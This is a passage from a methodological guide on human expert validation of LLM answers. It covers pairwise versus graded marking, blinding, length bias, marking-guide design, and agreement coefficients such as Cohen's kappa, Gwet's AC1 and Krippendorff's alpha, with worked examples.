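In a pairwise design, the expert sees two answers to the same question and says which is better. Experts often find this easier than grading. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025), which is about marking search results, cites earlier studies in which assessors agreed with each other more on preferences than on grades. A pairwise design produces a win rate, the share of comparisons that a system wins, with ties usually counted separately or as half a win.

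Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used this design on a large scale for OpenAI in *GDPval*. They collected tasks such as writing legal memos and producing engineering designs from 44 occupations, each with a piece of work by an experienced professional. For a subset of 220 tasks, professionals from the same occupation received the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work to rank. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. A comparison took over an hour on average. The graders also wrote detailed justifications, which the researchers sorted to find out why models lost.

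Two experts judging the same attempt agreed 71% of the time, counting the same choice as full agreement and a tie against a winner as half. On this measure, two people tossing coins would score 50%, and two people choosing at random among win, loss and tie would score about 56%. So even with an hour for each comparison, the experts often disagreed about which piece of work was better.

A win rate can't replace an accuracy score, because a losing answer may still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues gave other experts a sample of the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human professional. In about 29% of their ratings, these experts judged the model's work bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic. In another 23%, they judged it better than the human's, contradicting the original graders. In the remaining ratings, nearly half of the total, they judged it acceptable but weaker.

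Conversely, a system can win most of its comparisons if its rival is poor. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors preferred a small medical model to GPT-4o 45% to 92% more often on factuality, relevance and conciseness. The company that trained the medical model ran the test. Even if the comparison was fair, a hospital can't tell from it how often either model was right.

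A team that uses pairs should also randomise the order of the two answers. In *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality*, the researchers randomly decided for each question whether the system's answer appeared as "Answer A" or "Answer B", so a habit of preferring the first answer could not favour either source. Style is harder to neutralise. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that LLM judges favoured assertive and wordy answers when choosing between two, even though they were told to judge only whether the answer did what the user asked. Their judgements were much steadier when they scored one answer at a time. Human experts may behave differently, but this is a reason not to assume that pairs are always safer.

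### Whole answers or single sentences

An expert can give one mark to the whole answer or a mark to each sentence. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 300 answers to 100 questions that patients had put to a health service. Each question had three answers, one from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Six physicians recruited through a freelance platform marked the answers, with three of them marking each one.

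The physicians marked correctness, relevance and whether the answer communicated risks. In one condition, they marked the answer as a whole. In the other, they saw an answer with one sentence highlighted and marked that sentence in context, for up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer. They alternated between the two conditions in blocks so that fatigue was spread across both methods.

The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, a chance-corrected coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from random marking. They calculated it both on the individual sentence marks and after combining those marks into one verdict per answer.

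| Criterion | Whole answer | Sentence marks, under the two scoring rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Marking by sentence improved agreement on correctness but greatly reduced it on relevance. This makes sense because a physician can check one factual claim largely by itself, while the relevance of a sentence depends on the rest of the answer. Agreement about risks stayed low either way. Highlighting a sentence doesn't help a physician notice that an answer omits a warning, because the physician has to think of the warning first.

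Marking individual sentences took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for marking the answer as a whole. For 100 answers, that is nearly 13 hours per expert instead of under 7. Bologna and colleagues found that marking only three sentences per answer took about as long as marking the answer as a whole, and that the ratings still correlated above 0.8 with those from six sentences.

Marking a random sample of three sentences from each answer may be enough to estimate the share of sentences that are correct, but it is risky if one false sentence makes the whole answer wrong. When one of an answer's eight sentences is false, an expert who reads three at random has only a 38% chance of seeing it, so experts will pass many wrong answers.

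The comparison has other limits. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 are now old models, and the questions covered only primary care. Bologna and colleagues could not be certain that the freelancers' credentials were current and genuine. The scoring rules also differed between the conditions. Whole answers got one of three marks, while the sentence marks were combined into a yes or no for each answer. The rule for combining them depended on the criterion. One incorrect sentence failed an answer on correctness, but one relevant sentence was enough to pass it on relevance. Randolph's kappa also depends on the number of categories, so 90% raw agreement gives 0.85 with three categories and 0.80 with two. That difference is too small to explain the fall in relevance, but it makes the smaller differences in the table less reliable.

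For 100 answers, it seems sensible to have the expert read every sentence and highlight any that is false, then judge completeness and relevance on the answer as a whole. *CQA-EVAL* did not test this combination, though its results favour this approach.

### What the experts see

A reference answer makes marking faster and more uniform, and it helps experts notice omissions. However, any mistakes in it carry over into the marking, and experts may fail a correct answer because it differs from the reference. Without a reference answer, experts rely on their own knowledge. The three surgeons in *ChatGPT's and Claude's responses to patient questions on deep vein thrombosis* judged accuracy using clinical judgement and current evidence, with no fixed guideline. This avoids errors from a reference answer but makes it harder to tell whether experts disagree about the facts or differ in how strictly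 they mark. One compromise is to give experts the official guidance and let them look things up.

If support by sources is a criterion, the experts need the cited documents open while they mark. The organisation should also forbid them from checking answers with a chatbot, which could repeat the mistake they are supposed to catch.

Blinding means hiding from the experts which system or person wrote an answer. Only 41 of the 142 studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed explicitly reported it, and 80 gave no information about it. Formatting can reveal the source even when names are removed, so the thrombosis study also gave all the answers the same font and layout.

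An answer's wording can also reveal its source. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style, and they warn that experts may have recognised OpenAI's models by their dashes, Claude by its use of the first person, and Grok because it sometimes called itself Grok. The evaluators in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared ChatGPT with physicians on questions about drug treatment, could reliably tell which answers came from ChatGPT, so the study was not effectively blind. The clinicians in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* also did better than chance at identifying the source.

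A team can test its blinding by asking the experts to guess which model wrote each answer. In *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, Ozcan and Allaf (2026) had three orthodontists mark answers from three models, then showed each of them 30 answers again and asked them to guess. The orthodontists were right 42%, 38% and 47% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Ozcan and Allaf concluded that the blinding had worked.

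Evidence that blinding changes expert marks is weaker than the standard advice suggests. In Ben Shitrit and colleagues' study, physicians gave LLM answers a median of 4 out of 5 whether or not they knew the source. But the two stages used different questions, and the physicians had questioned the models themselves in the unblinded stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blinding. With only five physicians, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

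When only one system is being validated, there is no need to hide which system wrote each answer, but other information can still sway an expert. The experts should not see each other's marks, an automatic grader's score, or a note that the developers consider a question difficult.

Each expert should receive the answers in a separate random order. If both mark them in the same order, both will be most tired, and perhaps most lenient, on the same items. Bologna and colleagues handed out their answers in batches of nine. At the average speeds, a batch took about 36 minutes to mark as whole answers and 69 minutes sentence by sentence. A strict time limit on each answer would push experts to skim the long ones, so it is better to limit the length of a session. The time spent on each item should also be recorded, so that hasty marks, such as one given after 20 seconds on a 400-word answer, can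 be rechecked.

### Length and fluency

Experts may give a long answer a high mark because it looks thorough. In the orthodontic study, word count correlated at 0.75 with the total score and at 0.84 with the comprehensiveness score. Gemini's English answers averaged 547 words, about twice as long as Claude's or GPT-4o's, and got the highest total. After Ozcan and Allaf adjusted for length, Gemini's total was slightly below the others'. The adjustment may go too far, though, because a longer answer often does cover more of the question, and the adjustment removes credit for that along with any bias.

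Longer answers don't always get higher marks. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* found no correlation between length and expert marks for accuracy, and weak negative correlations for completeness and quality. A strict marking rule can also penalise long answers, as in the legal evaluation.

In *CQA-EVAL*, experts gave physicians' answers only 0.78 for correctness when they marked whole answers, but 0.99 when they marked them by sentence. GPT-4's answers went from 0.92 to 0.98. The physicians' answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that experts reading whole answers mistook brevity for lower quality. Alternatively, the experts may have noticed what the short answers left out, which a rater can't see from a single sentence.

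The length of an answer may also affect whether people notice errors in it. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals from various fields to judge an LLM's answers to critical-thinking questions, some of which ended in a wrong conclusion. The participants rejected an estimated 54% of wrong answers of medium length, but only 25% of short ones and 31% of long ones. The exact pattern may not carry over to expert marking, because the study had only seven wrong answers, no answer was longer than 150 words, and the participants were not specialists in the subject.

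Requiring experts to tie each mark to something in the text, by highlighting the false sentence or naming the missing point, leaves them less room to reward an answer for sounding thorough. Word counts are easy to record and let the analyst check afterwards whether long answers passed more often.

### The guide, the pilot and the freeze

The written guide should define every mark and then work through borderline cases, because most disagreements between raters will come from these. Such cases might include an answer that gives last year's threshold when the difference is £10, one whose first sentence is false but whose third corrects it, and one that is right but tells the reader to consult a professional about something they could easily do alone. A ruling on each, with an example, is more useful than another paragraph of definition. Ozcan and Allaf found in their pilot that abstract descriptions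 of "personalisation" left too much room for interpretation, so they added visible signs, such as a direct mention of the patient's wedding or job interview.

A pilot round, like the one in the hospital example, should use answers that will not count towards the accuracy figure, because experts who have discussed an answer can no longer mark it independently. *Evaluating the reliability, quality, and readability of AI-generated patient education* reports holding such a session before formal scoring and excluding its answers from the final analysis. A pilot also needs enough wrong answers. If the system is right 85% of the time, 20 random answers will contain about three wrong ones, so it makes sense to add a few known failures.

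People tend to change even a careful marking guide once they start marking. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine practitioners grade an LLM's outputs, mostly lists of names it had extracted from tweets. Some added criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they had not foreseen, and others reinterpreted existing criteria. Two people began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to accept outputs in which most entries were proper nouns. Several went back to change earlier grades. One said the tool they were using should make everyone look at 20 examples before setting criteria.

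Some of these revisions reflect learning, and a guide that never changed would keep its authors' first guesses. But the change on proper nouns lowered the standard to fit what the system did. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same concern, asking how much people who revise criteria after seeing outputs are reacting to quirks of those outputs.

One safeguard is to have the experts draft their criteria from the questions alone, before they see any outputs. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked five dietitians and five mathematics teachers to do this in *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models*, and the experts' criteria were already detailed and specific. Lay users paid more attention to whether an answer was usable, so it may help to ask a few of them to comment on the draft criteria.

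After the pilot, the organisation freezes the guide. If a case comes up that the guide doesn't cover, someone writes a ruling, and both experts apply it to every item it affects, including those they have already marked. Otherwise, an answer's mark could depend on whether the experts reached it before or after the ruling.

Repeating items shows whether an expert's standard has changed. Bologna and colleagues had each physician mark six answers at the start of the study and again at the end. When marking whole answers, the physicians matched their earlier marks 97% of the time for correctness but only 47% for communicating risks. Six answers are too few to measure consistency precisely, and ten are not much better. An expert who repeats the same mark 90% of the time still has a 35% chance of matching on all ten. A few repeats can therefore reveal serious inconsistency, but they can't establish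 that an expert is consistent.

### A one-page protocol for the running example

The protocol below suits two experts who each mark the same 100 answers. Each expert also marks 30 pilot answers and ten repeats, which makes 140 markings. At 15 minutes per marking, each expert needs 35 hours.

1. **Claim.** Write down the system's version, the population of questions, and whose judgement the accuracy will represent.
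2. **Material.** Show the question, the answer in a uniform layout, and any documents it cites. Allow official guidance, but no chatbots. Provide no reference answer and no earlier marks.
3. **Faults.** For each answer, the expert highlights any false statement or unsupported citation, then writes down any missing point without which the reader would probably act wrongly.
4. **Mark.** The answer is right if it addresses the question and has none of these faults. Otherwise it is wrong. Tone, spelling and length do not count. An expert who is unsure says so but still chooses.
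5. **Severity.** For each wrong answer, the expert records whether the fault is minor, serious or dangerous, and gives a reason in one sentence.
6. **Pilot.** Both experts mark 20 answers from outside the 100, including some known failures, and discuss their differences. They revise the guide, try it on ten new answers, and freeze it.
7. **Order.** Each expert gets a different random order, in sessions of ten answers. The form records the time spent on each.
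8. **Repeats.** Ten answers return, unannounced, at least a week after their first marking. Only the first mark counts towards accuracy.
9. **Independence.** The experts do not discuss any of the 100 answers until both have finished. Questions about the guide go to a coordinator, who sends every ruling to both experts and keeps the original of any mark that changes.
10. **Handover.** The coordinator locks both sets of marks, calculates agreement from them, and only then sends the splits to adjudication.

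## Measuring agreement between experts

When both experts have marked all 100 items, the coordinator can count how often their marks match. This count can mislead, because two experts who accept nearly everything will match on most items however carefully they read.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

In the running example, suppose each expert is the one who rejects in five of the ten splits.

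| | Expert B accepts | Expert B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A accepts | 82 | 5 | 87 |
| Expert A rejects | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The marks match on 82 + 8 = 90 of the 100 items, so percent agreement is 90%. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of teaching notes, warns that this figure does not account for the agreement expected between two unrelated sets of marks. If expert B had accepted all 100 answers without reading them, B would still have matched expert A on 87.

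In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed a coefficient, kappa, that allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each expert gave the same numbers of accepts and rejects but assigned them to answers at random. In the example, each expert accepts 87% of the answers, so with random marking both would accept 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.757 of the answers and both would reject 0.13 × 0.13 = 0.017, for a chance agreement of 0.774. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774) = 0.56, which means the experts achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when every mark matches, 0 when the marks match as often as random ones would, and negative when they match less often than that.

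Kappa hardly depends on which expert rejected the answer in each disagreement. If expert A had rejected the answer in all ten, kappa would have been 0.57, slightly higher because unequal acceptance rates lower the agreement expected by chance. Like percent agreement, kappa can't show whether one expert is stricter.

### Why kappa falls when most answers are right

Kappa depends on prevalence, here the share of answers that the experts accept. In each of the three sets of marks below, the experts disagree on ten answers, five in each direction, so percent agreement is 90%.

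| Both accept | Both reject | Split | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.500 | 0.80 |
| 82 | 8 | 10 | 0.774 | 0.56 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

The formula can also be written as one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Observed disagreement is 0.10 in every row. Chance disagreement is 0.50 in the top row but only 0.095 in the bottom row, because two people who each accept 95% of answers at random will rarely differ. The same ten disagreements therefore amount to 20% of chance disagreement in the top row and about 105% in the bottom row.

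Kappa can be close to zero even when raters agree on nearly every score, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people scored the quality of medical conversations. On one criterion, 97% of their scores were identical, but kappa was −0.01 because nearly every conversation had received the top score.

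The effect can also make a less consistent set of marks look better. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two people read survey comments and marked whether each showed an opinion settled before the study began. On 100 randomly chosen comments, they agreed 96% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80. The researchers then added another 100 that included extra comments likely to be positive. Across all 200, agreement fell to 92.5% but kappa rose to 0.83. Positive marks made up about 11% of the random set and 31% of the combined one.

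A good system gives few wrong answers, so kappa tends to be low when experts validate it. Kappas are therefore not comparable between validation sets on which accuracy differs. A supplier that tests on deliberately hard questions may report a higher kappa than a hospital that samples real ones, even if their experts are equally careful. A team that fixes its system and repeats the validation may find that kappa falls even though the experts agree more often.

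### The dispute over Gwet's AC1

In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) developed a coefficient called AC1 that avoids the paradox. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of answers that the two experts accept. In the running example, chance agreement is 2 × 0.87 × 0.13 = 0.226, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.226) / (1 − 0.226) = 0.87. For the three rows of the table, AC1 is 0.80, 0.87 and 0.89.

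Kappa's chance term is calculated as if every mark were a guess. It therefore attributes 77 of the experts' 90 matches to luck, which is implausibly many for experts. Gwet's AC1 instead assumes that experts are certain about some items and guess at random on the others, so they can agree by luck only where at least one of them is guessing. A nearly even balance of accepts and rejects may be a sign of guessing, and Gwet uses that balance to estimate how much guessing there was. The resulting chance term can never exceed 0.5, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out, whereas kappa's can approach 1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet co-authored, tested both coefficients on clinicians' diagnoses of personality disorders in 67 patients. It found AC1 more stable and recommended it.

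Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that AC1's chance term, 2π(1 − π), is also the probability that two independent raters with the same acceptance rate will *disagree*. In the running example, kappa's chance term is 0.774 and AC1's is 0.226, which sum to 1. AC1 therefore rises as the marks become more lopsided, although lopsided marks make agreement by luck easier. In Vach and Gerke's example, two raters each accept 90 of 100 items and never reject the same one. They agree on 80 items, the fewest possible at those acceptance rates, yet kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

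In a hypothetical example, two experts each independently catch 80% of the wrong answers and mistakenly reject 3% of the right ones. Both mark the same three systems, which increase in quality. The last column gives agreement on rejections, meaning how often one expert also rejects an answer that the other rejects.

| Wrong answers in the set | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on rejections |
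|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 90% | 0.61 | 0.87 | 67% |
| 5% | 93% | 0.44 | 0.92 | 48% |
| 2% | 94% | 0.27 | 0.93 | 30% |

The experts' skill is constant, so the falling kappa does not mean they have become worse, which supports Gwet. But the fall also reflects a real change. When wrong answers are rare, false alarms make up more of the rejections, so a single expert's rejection is weaker evidence that an answer is wrong. AC1 rises throughout and does not show this. People usually run a validation to find out how often a system is wrong, so what they most need to know is how far to trust a rejection, and AC1 alone does not tell them.

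It is better to show the full table of four counts and report agreement separately for accepted and rejected answers. Agreement on rejections is twice the number of items both experts rejected, divided by that figure plus the number they disagreed on. In the running example this is 16 / (16 + 10), or 62%. For acceptances it is 164 / (164 + 10), or 94%. Most readers will see from these figures that the experts recognise good answers consistently and bad ones much less so. In the set where both experts accepted 90 answers and rejected none together, agreement on rejections is zero, which is a clearer warning than a kappa of −0.05 or an AC1 of 0.89.

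*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports all four counts alongside kappa, AC1 and raw agreement when comparing one person's labels with a language model's. Both kinds of label were common, and kappa and AC1 were both 0.94, so the choice between them made no difference. Readers can use the four counts to calculate any agreement coefficient for two raters. The free R package irrCAC, documented on CRAN, R's software archive, calculates such coefficients from a single table.

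### Grades, larger panels and missing marks

Cohen's kappa fits two experts who choose between unordered marks. Other arrangements need other coefficients.

| Marks | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two experts, right or wrong | Cohen's kappa, with the full table |
| Two experts, ordered grades | Weighted kappa |
| Three or more experts, unordered marks, none missing | Fleiss' kappa |
| Any number of experts, some marks missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
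| Numerical scores | Intraclass correlation |

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. On a four-point scale with linear weights, grades one step apart count as two-thirds of a match, and grades two steps apart count as one-third. With quadratic weights, a one-step difference counts as eight-ninths of a match, so the choice of weights belongs in the report. In *AcuityBench* (2026), two people rated on a four-level scale how urgently each of a model's answers told a patient to seek care. They chose the same level for 73% of 116 answers, and their linearly weighted kappa was 0.77. Both figures exclude 16 answers that at least one of them marked "unclear". Counting those as disagreements lowers exact agreement to 64%, so a form that lets experts skip hard items can make them look more consistent than they are.

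Fleiss' kappa handles three or more experts but needs the same number of marks on every item. Krippendorff's alpha, which is calculated from disagreement rather than agreement, works with any number of experts and any kind of scale, and uses every item that has at least two marks. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, found in simulations that the two were practically identical on complete, unordered data. When the researchers deleted half the marks at random, Fleiss' kappa was off by more than 20% because it had to drop every incomplete item, while alpha was almost unaffected. Alpha is therefore the natural choice for a partial-overlap design, in which only some items get a second mark. It doesn't remove the prevalence effect, though, and in the running example it is 0.56, the same as Cohen's kappa.

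Randolph's kappa, which Bologna and colleagues used to compare whole-answer and sentence marking, sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible marks. With two marks, it equals twice the percent agreement minus one, or 0.80 in all three of the 90% tables. Prevalence doesn't affect it, but only because it is percent agreement on a different scale. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) reports it as PABAK, next to Cohen's kappa. The two values were close, at 0.81 and 0.78, because the labels were only moderately imbalanced, with 38 of the 53 records under one label and 15 under the other.

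The usual measure for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. An ordinary correlation is unsuitable, and the textbook chapter *Reliability and measurement error* calls it useless for detecting systematic bias. If one expert always scores two points below another, their scores correlate perfectly, but an intraclass correlation for absolute agreement counts that gap as disagreement.

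The single form of the intraclass correlation describes the reliability of one expert's scores, and the average form describes the reliability of the panel's mean score. The mean is more stable because individual quirks partly cancel. If the single value is r and the panel has k experts, the average value is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For example, three experts with a single value of 0.50 have an average value of 0.75. Papers often report only the average value, which is larger, but an organisation that will later have one expert mark each answer needs the single value.

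The coefficient also depends on what the experts are asked to judge. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a university chatbot that explains how to postpone an exam. Three raters scored its answers to 43 questions from 0 to 2 for correctness. They also scored 39 of the answers for groundedness, meaning whether the university's documents supported them.

| Criterion | Scored the same by all three | Krippendorff's alpha | Fleiss' kappa |
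|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 90% | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Correctness | 56% | 0.69 | 0.52 |

The same three raters were consistent on one question and much less so on the other, so a single agreement figure for the whole exercise would have been misleading. The two coefficients also differ on correctness, where raters often split between a 1 and a 2. The ordered form of alpha that Farinas and colleagues used treats this split as partial agreement, while Fleiss' kappa treats it as complete disagreement. A team that picks its coefficient after seeing the results can report agreement 0.17 higher without changing a rating, which is a good reason to name the coefficient in the protocol.

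Uniformly high scores lower the intraclass correlation much as a high acceptance rate lowers kappa. In *Beyond accuracy*, Zhao, Zhang and Liu (2026) asked three obstetric and midwifery experts, each with more than 15 years' experience, to score answers about care after childbirth on five-point scales. The experts first practised together on sample answers. The first stage covered 180 answers to standard questions drawn from clinical guidelines. The intraclass correlation for the panel's average was only 0.44 for correctness and 0.41 for safety, and it was 0.19 for a single expert's safety scores.

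Zhao and colleagues suggest that the answers were too alike. ChatGPT 5.5's final correctness score, the median of the three experts' scores, was exactly 4 for all 90 of its answers. When answers differ so little, slight disagreements between experts account for most of the variation in scores. In the second stage the same experts scored answers to real questions from 120 women, and the panel's intraclass correlation rose to 0.90 for both correctness and safety.

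The second-stage calculation pooled the answers of two models whose average correctness scores were 4.75 and 3.35, so some of the high reliability may come from the experts consistently preferring one model's answers to the other's. A hospital that scored only the better model's answers could easily find much lower reliability.

### How precise a coefficient is on 100 items

An agreement coefficient is an estimate from a sample and needs a confidence interval as much as accuracy does. *Modified T2 Statistics for Improved Detection of Aided Cortical Auditory Evoked Potentials*, a study of hearing tests in infants, uses a simple standard error for kappa:

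standard error = √(observed agreement × observed disagreement / n) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the running example, the standard error of kappa is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 100) / 0.226, or 0.133. The 95% interval is 0.56 ± 1.96 × 0.133, or 0.30 to 0.82, while the interval for percent agreement is about 83% to 94%. Kappa is much less certain because it depends heavily on the rejected answers, and the two experts rejected only 18 different answers between them. Agreement on rejections, at 62%, is uncertain for the same reason and could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The experts would have to mark nearly 700 items to narrow the interval for kappa to 0.10 either side.

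The formula treats chance agreement as known and always gives a symmetrical interval, so it is best used as a rough check. The bootstrap is safer for a published figure. A computer draws 100 items at random from the original 100, allowing repeats and keeping the marks on each item together, and calculates kappa for the new set. It repeats this at least a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

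Ashkinaze and colleagues used 2,000 such draws. One of their pairs, a language model and a human rater, agreed on 95 of the 100 random comments. Kappa was 0.71, with an interval from 0.39 to 0.93; the simple formula would have given 0.46 to 0.96. The published totals imply that only 12 comments received a positive mark from either rater, so there was little data on the comments that mattered, which the 95% agreement figure alone doesn't show. The two human raters had 96% agreement and a kappa of 0.80, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.96.

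For larger panels, some widely used methods give confidence intervals that are too narrow. Zapf and colleagues simulated three, five and ten raters marking 50, 100 and 200 items. The bootstrap came close to its stated 95% coverage, but fell somewhat short with three raters or small samples. The textbook interval for Fleiss' kappa contained the true value too rarely in most cases, even with 1,000 items. Gwet, in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, explains that researchers have been misusing the kappa variance formula, which is not valid for confidence intervals. Krippendorff's bootstrap method for alpha, which doesn't keep the marks on each item together, had a median coverage of only 60% at 100 items. Common add-ons for SPSS and SAS use this method, so a team that reports alpha should check which bootstrap its software uses.

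### Where the labels come from

Most papers give the coefficient a verbal label. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026), two health experts marked 100 queries, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.764, which the paper calls "substantial" according to standard interpretations. These come from Landis and Koch's *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977), which labels agreement "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but recommended them as a useful guide.

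Users of alpha more often cite Klaus Krippendorff, who recommended at least 0.80 but accepted values down to 0.667 for tentative conclusions. He gave these thresholds in a 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and broadcasts, and took them from the practice of an earlier study of television. They are a working rule from one research field and were not derived from the consequences of a wrong mark in medicine or tax.

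For the intraclass correlation, Zhao and colleagues use a different set of bands, from Koo and Li, in which "good" starts at 0.75 and "excellent" at 0.90. A value of 0.78 can therefore count as "substantial", "good" or enough only for tentative conclusions, depending on the coefficient and the source the team cites.

The labels are also unstable on small sets. In the running example, if one expert had rejected one more of the answers that the other rejected, kappa would have risen from 0.56 to 0.61 and agreement from "moderate" to "substantial". The interval from 0.30 to 0.82 runs from "fair" to "almost perfect". *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) kept only measures on which a human coder and an automatic one reached a kappa above 0.60, checked on up to 100 replies. Dropping measures that coders can't apply consistently is sensible, and one of those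 dropped had a kappa of just 0.28. But another had 0.54, which is hard to distinguish from a passing score on so few items.

The labels should not be applied to AC1. Landis and Koch wrote them for kappa, and Vach and Gerke reject using them for AC1, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. The running example shows why, since the same 200 marks give a kappa of 0.56, which is "moderate", and an AC1 of 0.87, which is "almost perfect".

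A high coefficient can depend on who the experts were. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) scored thousands of model answers using marking rules they had written together. They point out that two people who do this will agree highly "almost by construction", so they had two outsiders apply the written rules to 191 of the answers. Weighted kappas between the outsiders ranged from 0.79 to 0.89 on the three criteria, which is much better evidence that the rules work for other people.

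A fixed agreement threshold is most useful as a prompt to investigate. AgreeStat, which publishes Gwet's handbook on the subject, expects standards to differ between fields, and within a field they should depend on the harm a wrong mark could cause. An organisation validating an assistant that finds canteen menus can accept 62% agreement on rejections. If the assistant advises on children's doses, the same figure means a dangerous answer might well pass a single expert.

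### Finding the cause of low agreement

A low coefficient doesn't show what caused it. Before looking for a cause, the team should check that the experts disagree often enough for it to matter. If 97 of 100 marks match but kappa is near zero, the set probably has too few wrong answers to show whether the experts can recognise them. Having the experts mark some known failures would help with this, but retraining them won't.

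If there are real disagreements, the easiest cause to test for is that one rater is more severe. When two experts are equally strict, each is equally likely to be the harsher one in any disagreement. With ten disagreements, the same expert would be harsher in all ten by chance in about one in 500 validations, so that result is strong evidence of a difference in severity. Being harsher in eight or more is only weak evidence, because it would happen by chance to one of the two experts in about one in nine validations.

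With three or more experts, the team can also compare average scores. In Farinas and colleagues' study, one rater's average correctness score was 1.14, while the others' were 1.28 and 1.30. Another method is to leave out each rater in turn and recalculate the coefficient. Neagu, Messer and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do I ...?* with people and language models sorting students' questions into categories. If agreement rises when one rater is left out, that rater is a source of disagreement, but may still be the only one applying the guide correctly.

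When the rating guide is unclear, experts' disagreements go in both directions and cluster on one kind of answer. Their written reasons usually reveal the problem. If one tax adviser writes "omits the exception for trusts" and the other writes "correct for an ordinary taxpayer", they agree about the law but differ about whom the answer is for, which the guide should have specified. Categories borrowed from another setting cause similar problems. One scheme that Neagu and colleagues tried had an "interface" category, originally meant for questions about the learning platform. Students on a programming course asked about programming interfaces, and agreement on that scheme was particularly low.

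The remedy is to revise the guide and test it on new items. Ashkinaze and colleagues did this in three rounds, each with ten comments chosen at random and ten likely positives. In each round, the two raters marked the comments separately, discussed every difference and rewrote the guide. After the third round, they no longer disagreed about how to apply it. They then stopped changing the guide and measured agreement on comments they had not discussed.

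Experts sometimes disagree even when they understand the guide in the same way and are about equally strict. In *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement* (Vossler, Feng and colleagues, 2026), six reviewers at a San Francisco hospital rated possible reasons why patients stayed too long, on a five-point scale. On the 18 reasons that all six rated, pairs of reviewers chose the same score 31.5% of the time and were within one point 72.6% of the time. Choosing scores at random would give 20% and 52%. Vossler and colleagues attribute the low exact agreement to the task being subjective.

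The team had already worked hard on the definitions by then. Early versions asked about the total length of a stay, and only after repeated discussion did the team realise that the clinicians were judging how smoothly a patient moved through each part of the hospital. The team rewrote the objective to match, but the reviewers' exact scores still differed more often than not. It makes sense to attribute disagreement to differences in professional judgement only after this kind of work, because people can also use that explanation to excuse a vague question.

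If each expert can cite a respectable source for their mark and neither changes it after reading the other's reason, that is good evidence of real professional disagreement. Two cardiologists, for example, may follow guidelines from different national bodies. Further training could make them agree only by teaching one of them to ignore a defensible view. The organisation should record such items as disputed and decide separately how to count them when calculating accuracy.

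## Settling disagreements and allowing for expert error

The two experts in the running example agree on 90 answers and split on ten, and the accuracy depends on how the organisation treats those ten. If both experts must accept an answer for it to count as right, accuracy is 82%. If one acceptance is enough, it is 92%. Adjudicating the ten split answers gives 85%. The choice of rule can change the result by ten points, so the organisation has to fix it before marking starts, as it does the cut-off for graded marks.

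### Ways to combine the marks

Each rule reduces one kind of mistake but increases another. Suppose every expert accepts 98% of right answers and catches 70% of wrong ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Right answers passed | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| One expert alone | 98% | 70% |
| Two experts, both must accept | 96% | 91% |
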